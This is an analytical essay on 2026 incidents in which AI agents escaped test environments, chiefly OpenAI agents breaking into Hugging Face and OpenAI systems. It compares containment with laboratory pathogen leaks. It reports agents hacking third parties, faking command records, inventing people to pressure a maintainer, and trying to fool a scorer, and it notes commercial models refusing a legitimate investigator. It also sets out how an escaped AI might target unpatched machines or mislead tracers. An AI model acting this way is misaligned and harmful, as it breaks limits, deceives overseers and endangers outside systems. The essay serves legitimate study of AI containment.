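Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security records. Several of these warnings together exposed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the agents had already spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

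Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. Its logs held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. At one minute per event, a person would need about 35 eight-hour days to read the whole log.

The leading commercial models refused to help, because an investigator has to show the model real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack.

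The refusals count against the hope that safeguards on commercial models will protect the outside world. OpenAI had switched off the hacking safeguards on the attacking models, while the safeguards on other models hindered the defender. Hugging Face could work around this because AI is its business and it has the hardware to run a large model. A hospital probably couldn't have done so during an attack. Someone commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for victims without that hardware, which would be useful to know before an attack.

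After the investigation, Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the intruders' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. This work also helped OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

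### Who did better

Hugging Face did not keep the agents out, although Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions against it failed. OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single compromised program to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. By the standard of keeping intruders out, the lab and the outside defender both failed, as the inference predicts.

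Hugging Face did far better than OpenAI at finding and removing the agents. It cut them off about two days after they first ran code on its servers. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the agents' first internet access to the alert that led it to stop the tests, and its one earlier attempt to shut them out had failed within days. This shows that an outside organisation can succeed at a task that a lab has just failed at, against the same AI. It doesn't show that Hugging Face was in the stronger position, because OpenAI left many of its advantages unused.

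Part of the explanation may be that hacking looks normal in a place that tests hacking. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning an internal network, found that they belonged to a hacking test and let them carry on. Nobody was supposed to be hacking inside Hugging Face, so similar activity there had no innocent explanation. Hacking is also easier to recognise at hospitals and banks than at AI developers, provided somebody is watching.

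But the attack was already fading when Hugging Face expelled the agents. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why. The remaining agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped with their test, and their activity there fell sharply before the company cut them off. Nobody knows how Hugging Face would have fared against 700 agents that kept going.

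Hugging Face could also remove the agents only from its own network. They kept running at OpenAI and spent the following days attacking its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Removing one set of agents was not enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package server.

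Only OpenAI could stop the agents altogether. By 23 July it had reported that it had shut down the models and locked away their weights, though on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. If the agents had fully escaped, nobody could have stopped them altogether. Every organisation they targeted would have had to repeat Hugging Face's success, and some would have been far less prepared.

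### Barriers defeated and barriers left open

The other failures of 2026 are weaker evidence about whether anyone can contain a capable AI, because in several of them nobody was trying to contain it. The table shows what barriers, if any, the AI faced in each case and who noticed.

| Case | The barrier | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Mythos, instructed to escape | Defeated | A researcher, when the model sent an email |
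| OpenAI's agents, May to July | Defeated, through unknown flaws | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude in tests built by Irregular, from January | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, in some cases months later |
| Agents in the British institute's tests, 25 to 28 July | Left open on purpose | The institute's security team |
| An OpenAI research model, 20 September | Defeated, through a gap in a filter | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes |
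| Claude on real websites, reported in October | Access to the web open, limits on what Claude could do there evaded | Anthropic |

In the first case, researchers told Claude Mythos to try to escape its test sandbox, and it did, using what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, it then went beyond its instructions and published details of the escape on several obscure public websites. The case is good evidence of the model's skill but shows little about whether it would have tried to escape unprompted.

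The Claude models in Irregular's tests had no barrier to defeat, so their breakouts are weak evidence about how hard Claude is to contain. They are better evidence about the defences of the organisations that Claude attacked. Anthropic found that Claude got in with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had needed previously unknown flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, from which Claude stole credentials that gave it further access.

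Two of the victims had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first review missed one as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this fourth break-in, which dated from January. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

The British case gives a better picture of outside defence. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer hesitated, the agent invented several people to press for approval, but the maintainer still refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute's security staff noticed on 28 July, when data left a test machine through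 Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of that alert, though some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

So two people outside the institute resisted an AI that was trying to deceive them. That is encouraging, but the institute warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. More than one agent misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used its Mythos 5 model. The institute no longer gives agents open internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

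In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases from the company's own evaluations and everyday use of Claude. Models that had web access evaded narrower limits, for example by getting data that required a fee or an access token, or by exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the July cases. These cases are evidence more about whether models obey limits than about whether labs can contain them.

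OpenAI's September breakout is harder to classify because the model had to look for a gap that somebody had left. The company had sealed the training environment, but the gap was in its filter for website-name lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after July were not enough. OpenAI detected the escape in minutes rather than weeks, but the automatic shutdown failed.

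OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and moved frontier training into environments with no live internet connection. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. In October, OpenAI reported that these models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are stronger evidence than the July breakout that a capable AI is hard to contain, because OpenAI was now trying hard to contain its models and watching for escapes. But OpenAI found these weaknesses itself and had a chance to fix them.

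Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and the developers count different things. Axios reports that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results by the time it called for these investigations. Many of those incidents would not count as breakouts.

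### What the agents wanted

The July agents were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them, and that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for answers. METR's more detailed account differs slightly. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that each task required as proof of success. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not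 have improved their scores.

The agents also did not behave as if they wanted to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the others cheat. Many looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained faked commands. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

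This limits what Hugging Face's success can show. The company did not face an AI that was determined to stay or hiding from human investigators. An AI with either aim might have moved more slowly and set off fewer alarms, and its attack might have continued after the first runs ended.

The limited damage is equally weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences were strong. The agents had obtained credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system, and a criminal directing the agents could have used these credentials for extortion or sabotage. Hugging Face avoided much of that harm because of the agents' goals, which a criminal's agents would not share.

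### A warning shot or an engineering failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reads it that way. On this view, the incident matters mainly because it shows that agents can now find unknown flaws, cooperate without permission and attack third parties without being told to. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

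University security experts have described the incident as an engineering failure, and OpenAI's own findings support this view. The company had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

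The engineering explanation accounts less well for what happened after the repairs. OpenAI closed the agents' first route in early July, but the agents found another as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI tightened its isolation again after the attack, but a model got out in September. These repeated breakouts suggest that the models find new openings faster than the staff can foresee them.

The two readings are compatible. In terms of the threshold model, the security experts say that *L*, the ability needed to defeat the lab, was too low, and OpenAI and Soares say that *a*, the ability of the AI, is rising quickly. Neither claim gives a value for *W*, the ability needed to defeat the world. The best evidence on *W* is what happened at Hugging Face, but it comes from only one well-equipped company facing agents that had little reason to stay.

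The AI safety researcher David Krueger has asked for proof that no copy of the models left OpenAI. Nobody has reported any loss of weights, which is reassuring but weaker than proof. METR's outside investigation could not provide that proof, because it covered nothing after 13 July and the extent of the security breach was outside its remit. The agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's own network after that date. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped to check OpenAI's main findings.

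The size of a frontier model's weights is a good reason to doubt that a copy got out. OpenAI describes agents downloading a private file of 731 megabytes. The weights might take up a million megabytes or more, over a thousand times as much, and a transfer that large should be conspicuous in network records. But the agents had also read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so an investigator would want to confirm that the records were complete. OpenAI could largely meet Krueger's demand by letting outsiders check the outgoing traffic from every machine that held the weights. If a copy did get out, switching off the models at OpenAI would not have ended the incident.

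## What laboratory leaks of pathogens show

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories dozens of times, and some kept spreading after the laboratory had closed, but few of these escapes became large epidemics. So failing to contain a pathogen in the lab does not imply failing against it in the wild. The exceptions help show what the outcome depends on.

Journalists compared AI with pathogens within days of the July breakout becoming public. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) contrasts biologists, who study dangerous viruses under strict rules against leaks, with AI developers, who have no such rules for their agents. That comparison is about preventing escapes, but what happened after pathogens got out is more useful for understanding AI in the wild.

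### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSLs). BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than good hygiene. At BSL-2, staff restrict entry and use ventilated cabinets for work that could create infectious droplets. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, so air flows into the laboratory rather than out of it. At BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets.

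American rules have more gaps than Gold's contrast suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, and that there is no overarching law with enforceable penalties outside the programme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Containment can fail even at the highest biosafety level, BSL-4. In December 2003, a military scientist at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan caught SARS, a severe lung disease, after hurriedly cleaning up a leak from a waste bag without the right protective equipment. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then flew to a conference in Singapore. Officials traced at least 74 people he might have infected, and none had caught the disease.

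### Four escapes

In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* records two cases. Janet Parker, a photographer at the school, died on 11 September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the case by Mark Pallen, describes a small, underfunded research group in inadequate premises. Investigators have long disputed how the virus got out, and Pallen offers a new explanation. Health officials traced, vaccinated and quarantined Parker's contacts, and her mother was the last case in the outbreak. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in an official history of the disease's eradication, reports no confirmed case in the field in the following decade.

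In the Beijing SARS outbreak of 2004, a graduate student at China's National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March, although she did not work with the virus. Researchers had taken samples out of a BSL-3 laboratory, believing they had killed the virus in them, and had used them in the general laboratory where the infected staff worked. According to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, the World Health Organization wanted further checks on the method of killing the virus but could not rule out other causes. If the samples were the source, the researchers relaxed their precautions because they wrongly thought the danger was under control, as people did in Irregular's AI tests.

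The student infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Another researcher at the institute caught the virus separately. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) counts these nine cases. Dhawan and colleagues count 11, because investigators later found two students who had caught SARS at the institute in February. The authorities closed the laboratory on 23 April, about four weeks after the first student fell ill, and screened travellers for symptoms. They also isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people in Beijing, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. No new cases appeared after 29 April.

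In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged drain at Pirbright in Surrey. The virus infects cattle, sheep and pigs, and both a government-authorised institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, kept it at the site. Partly treated waste leaked into the ground, and floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards farms. People had known about the damage but had not repaired it. The virus reached eight premises. Dhawan and colleagues report 278 infected animals, 1,578 culled and about £200 million in losses.

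Officials thought they had stopped that outbreak after they killed the animals on two infected farms and found no further infection within 10 kilometres. Five weeks later, the disease appeared on a farm outside that zone. *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (Cottam, Wadsworth et al., 2008) describes how researchers compared complete virus genomes, often within a day or two of receiving a sample. In part of an earlier outbreak, the virus had gained about 4.5 mutations on average as it passed from one farm to the next. The new sample differed from the first farm's by nine, so the researchers predicted that the virus had passed through infected farms that nobody had found. Inspectors then found several more, including one where the disease had been present for between two and five weeks. Mutations shared by both clusters also showed that the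 September cases came from the August ones, not from a second leak.

Nobody contained the influenza of 1977. The H1N1 type had disappeared from people in 1957, then returned in China in May 1977 and in Russia in November. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* describes its rapid spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza surveillance could only track the virus. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, put the number of infections in the millions. The disease was usually mild in the young, but estimates of deaths vary widely. The Soviet Union reported its outbreak to the WHO only late in the year, months after the first Chinese cases.

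The origin of the 1977 virus is less certain than the other three. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Circulating influenza mutates constantly, so someone had probably kept this virus in storage. The paper considers a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial most likely. Dhawan and colleagues say a laboratory release has been widely accepted since about 2010, but *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says nobody has confirmed these theories.

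If the source was a vaccine trial, researchers gave people the virus on purpose, and the case is more like a faulty product than a containment failure. A known example is the polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories sold in 1955. It had passed the required safety tests, but some batches contained live virus, which severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten. The equivalent in AI would be a company releasing a dangerous model that had passed its tests, which a better sandbox would not prevent.

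### How many exposures lead to outbreaks

Most laboratory accidents infect nobody. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, received 273 reports of releases in 2024. A "release" may be only a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Staff were exposed in 231 cases, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment. None of them fell ill, and nothing spread outside a laboratory. Of 215 releases reported to the program in 2023, one made a worker ill, and that worker infected nobody else. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people affected by such incidents between 2016 and 2024, about 36 of whom developed an infection.

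These figures are less reassuring about a virus like SARS than they look. Even if all 231 American exposures had carried the same risk, zero outbreaks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3% per exposure. The risks also differ greatly, since botulinum toxin can't spread from one person to another and some of the bacteria on the American list rarely do.

Lists of known escapes show a much worse record. Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 (80%) led to cases in the community. But a leak that infects nobody is much less likely to be listed. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infections of laboratory workers and 16 escapes, and warn that the true numbers could be far higher. Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 high-risk events, only three of which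 appeared in an earlier review of academic papers. Few countries require anyone to report such accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

Like the list of 70 leaks, METR's collection of 44 AI incidents shows what can go wrong but not how often. Anthropic's count of six attacks in 141,006 test runs is more like the American exposure figures, because it includes the runs in which nothing happened. Regular counts of this kind from every developer would be valuable, and biology already has a working example.

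### When an escape becomes an epidemic

An escaped pathogen can sustain an epidemic only if its reproduction number, R, stays above 1. R is the average number of new cases that one case causes. If R is 0.8, one escaped case leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. Including the first case, the expected total is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by luck. The simplest model of this, called a branching process, assumes that each case infects a random number of others, independently of every other case. Suppose this number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 3. Each case then has a 1/4 chance of infecting nobody, and each higher number is three-quarters as likely as the one before.

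Let *q* be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. It dies out if the first case infects nobody, or if every person infected starts a chain that dies out. This gives:

*q* = 1/4 + (3/16)*q* + (9/64)*q*² + … = 1 / (4 − 3*q*)

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/3, and the probability that a branching process dies out is the smaller one. One escaped case therefore has a one in three chance of dying out even though R is 3. The chance that five separate cases all die out is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4%, so one escape that dies out is poor evidence that the next four will too.

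Real diseases often spread more unevenly than this. Epidemiologists measure the unevenness with a number called *k*, and a smaller *k* means fewer people cause most of the infections. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that *k* = 1 gives the geometric distribution and that outbreaks with a low *k* often die out early. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites an estimate of *k* = 0.16 for SARS, meaning roughly 16% of cases caused 80% of the infections. The table compares the two patterns.

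| R | One case dies out (*k* = 1) | Five cases all die out (*k* = 1) | One case dies out (*k* = 0.16) | Five cases all die out (*k* = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 13% | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.4% | 76% | 26% |

For the same average number of people infected per case (R), an escaped pathogen is much more likely to die out if a few people cause most of the infections, but the outbreaks that do take hold are worse. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that when spreading is this uneven, a large outbreak can occur even if R is below 1.

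The SARS escapes fit this pattern. Six people are known to have caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and five of them infected nobody. With R = 3 and *k* = 0.16, the model predicts that 62% of cases infect nobody, so luck could explain much of this good record. In Beijing, the student and the nurse caused all seven infections outside the laboratory and the other nine people caused none, an average of 0.64 per case. But any outbreak that has ended will have an average below 1, so we can't infer from it what R would have been if nobody had responded.

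The response probably mattered too. People with SARS are not infectious before symptoms appear, according to the WHO, so officials can prevent most of the spread by isolating people soon after they fall ill. Influenza can spread before people feel ill, which makes isolation far less effective.

R does not measure all the harm an escape can do. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. *Brucella* hardly ever passes from person to person, so its R among people is close to zero. Yet 10,528 people tested positive, almost all of them apparently infected by the factory's emissions.

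The July breakout was more like the Lanzhou leak than the Beijing one. Nobody has reported that a copy of the model left OpenAI's machines, so the AI's R in the wild was apparently zero. But a leak that continues can do great damage even if what escapes doesn't replicate.

### Patches, logs and disconnection

If an AI's weights escaped, the reproduction number R would apply to its copies much as it does to infections. The main tools of epidemic control all have counterparts in computing.

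A patch works like immunity. If a share *p* of the population is immune and infections happen at random, R falls to R × (1 − *p*). Starting from an R of 3, patching 60% of machines reduces it to 1.2, and the AI still spreads. Patching 70% reduces it to 0.9, and the AI eventually dies out. But a patch protects against only one flaw, and an AI that can find new flaws may get in through another. The 1977 influenza spread in a generation with no immunity to it, and machines with an unknown flaw are similarly unprotected against an AI that finds that flaw.

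Network logs can serve the same purpose as contact tracing. In Singapore in 2003, investigators listed 84 people whom an infected student might have exposed: 8 at home, 2 in the community, 32 in hospital and 42 at work. Logs could provide a similar list of every machine that an infected server had contacted, within minutes if the owners kept the logs and shared them. Defenders could also look for missing links in the chain of infection, as Cottam and colleagues did. If a copy carries credentials stolen from a company that has reported no intrusion, that company may have an infected machine it has not found.

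Disconnecting a machine is like quarantine, in that defenders can act on suspicion, before they know who or what is infected. After the Pirbright leak, officials culled more than five animals for every one that was infected. Computer owners can be even more cautious and lose less, since they can wipe a suspect machine and restore it from a clean backup. Disconnection does much more harm when patients or a power supply depend on the machine, so a hospital may wait for proof of infection when a university department would not.

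The nurse in Beijing infected more people than everyone else in the outbreak combined. AI would probably spread unevenly too. A copy in a large data centre could start hundreds more, while a copy on a single stolen machine might start none. Defenders should therefore watch most closely the places where one copy could become many, much as health officials do with hospitals.

### Differences that favour defenders

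A virus needs only a body to replicate, and billions of people are potential hosts, whereas a copy of a capable AI needs expensive hardware. This keeps R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, lower for the AI. Defenders can also patch software far faster than they can vaccinate people, though only where owners install the patches.

### Differences that favour the AI

A pathogen infects whoever happens to be nearby, so immune people also protect others by blocking its spread. An AI can search for the machines that are still vulnerable. Suppose 950 of 1,000 machines have a patch. If a worm that attacks at random had an R of 3 before the patch, its R would fall to 0.15 and it would soon die out. An AI that could identify the 50 unpatched machines before attacking might keep an R close to 3 until it had taken most of them. Patching still limits the damage to 50 machines, but the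 patches on other machines do little to protect those 50.

Planning also makes the branching model less reliable, because the model treats every case as independent. Copies of an AI could warn one another about a defence or share a technique that worked, as the July agents did on their message board, so five escaped copies might do better than five separate attempts. An AI could also mislead the people tracing it. The mutations that exposed the hidden farms near Pirbright were reliable evidence because a virus cannot forge them, but METR found faked commands in some of the July agents' transcripts.

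Most escaped pathogens were also already familiar. The world had stopped a much larger SARS epidemic the year before the Beijing outbreak, and doctors had used smallpox vaccine for well over a century. Britain had fought foot-and-mouth in 2001, and the virus that escaped from Pirbright came from a farm sample collected in 1967. But AI developers test their newest and most capable systems, which nobody outside the lab has faced. The pathogen cases therefore probably make outside defence look easier than it would be against an unreleased AI. They are a better guide to an escape by a model similar to one already in public use.

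Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI can choose when to act. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reports that the WHO thought the Beijing outbreak was over because more than three weeks had passed since officials isolated the last patient. SARS takes at most about ten days to cause symptoms, so anyone the patient had infected would already have fallen ill. A copy of an AI could stay inactive for three weeks or three years, and defenders who saw nothing in that time could not conclude that they had removed it. However, an inactive copy does no harm, and the flaws it relied on may be gone by the time it restarts.

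## How a head start changes the answer

An escaped pathogen threatens the outside world immediately, but if an AI breaks out without its weights, defenders may have months before they face an AI as capable as the one that escaped. By the time they do, and premise 2 holds, they may be better prepared.

### Lead time and preparation time

Suppose a developer's new model could break into most hospital networks. Hospitals need *D* months to prepare for such attacks, and others can use an equally capable model *L* months after the developer reaches the capability. If hospitals start preparing as soon as the developer reaches it, they are exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger.

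With *D* = 9 months, a 6-month lead leaves the hospitals exposed for 3 months, and a 12-month lead leaves no exposure. If the weights escape on the first day, there is no lead and the hospitals are exposed for all 9 months.

A breakout in which the weights don't escape, like the one in July, leaves the lead unchanged and warns people outside the lab. Hospitals can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. If they heard of it in month 4, they would finish preparing in month 13 and, with a lead of 6 months, be exposed for 7 months. If a breakout made the news in month 1, they would finish in month 10 and be exposed for 4 months. So a containment failure can leave the outside world safer than successful containment that nobody heard about, if people act on the warning. Some did in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

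In reality, developers keep producing new capabilities. Suppose a more dangerous one arrives every 4 months and hospitals must prepare for each separately. With *D* = 9 and *L* = 6, hospitals would be exposed for 3 months out of every 4. With *D* = 10, they would always be exposed.

### The adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged more work on adapting society to AI, alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and still have time to prepare.

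Toner observes that the best models cost more and more to train, while matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains a little uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous capability from criminals indefinitely would therefore be invasive and would fail anyway.

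She still favours delaying its spread, which increases *L*. The other way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast a capability before any model has it, so that preparation starts sooner. With *D* = 9 and *L* = 6, a forecast three months ahead would remove the exposure.

Defenders can use the time to repair software, and developers can help by giving them early access to the new model. Toner also suggests measures that need no AI, such as plans for recovering from a large cyberattack and stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic.

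Governments can use the head start to make rules, though six months is a short time to pass legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that US law require companies to assess the risks of each frontier model and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Such rules could prevent some containment failures, but they would do little about a model that anyone can already download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models so far does not cover open models.

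Toner recognises that the buffer may be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take over.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made the most deliberate use of a lead so far. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It therefore withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws first (Anthropic, 2026).

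The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, which had patched 75 of them.

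This was partly because maintainers had had little time. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic's policy generally allows 90 days before disclosure. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The table shows the open-source figures for flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, took the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard.

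| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. They fixed roughly 100 a month in between, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years.

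VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list of individual flaws, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. That makes 629 the better measure of safety. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

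The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not describing security flaws. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The public figures also leave out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

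Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access far more effectively. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms. Its *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

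But Mozilla controls its own code and pays staff to repair it. Other companies in that position were also quick. Anthropic reports that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. *D* may therefore be a few weeks for a well-staffed company and several years for a small group of volunteers.

*D* also has to include the time users take to install a patch, because attackers can work out the flaw from it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them. Open-weight models can do this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox patches that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

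### How far open-weight models trail

For most criminals, the lead ends when an open-weight model catches up. A rival company may match the leader sooner, but if it keeps its model closed, it can still monitor and ban users.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February. On simulated attacks that took many steps, it matched a model from the previous November.

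Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result in October, estimating that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. For general ability, it found that the gap had averaged four months since January. These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain the difference.

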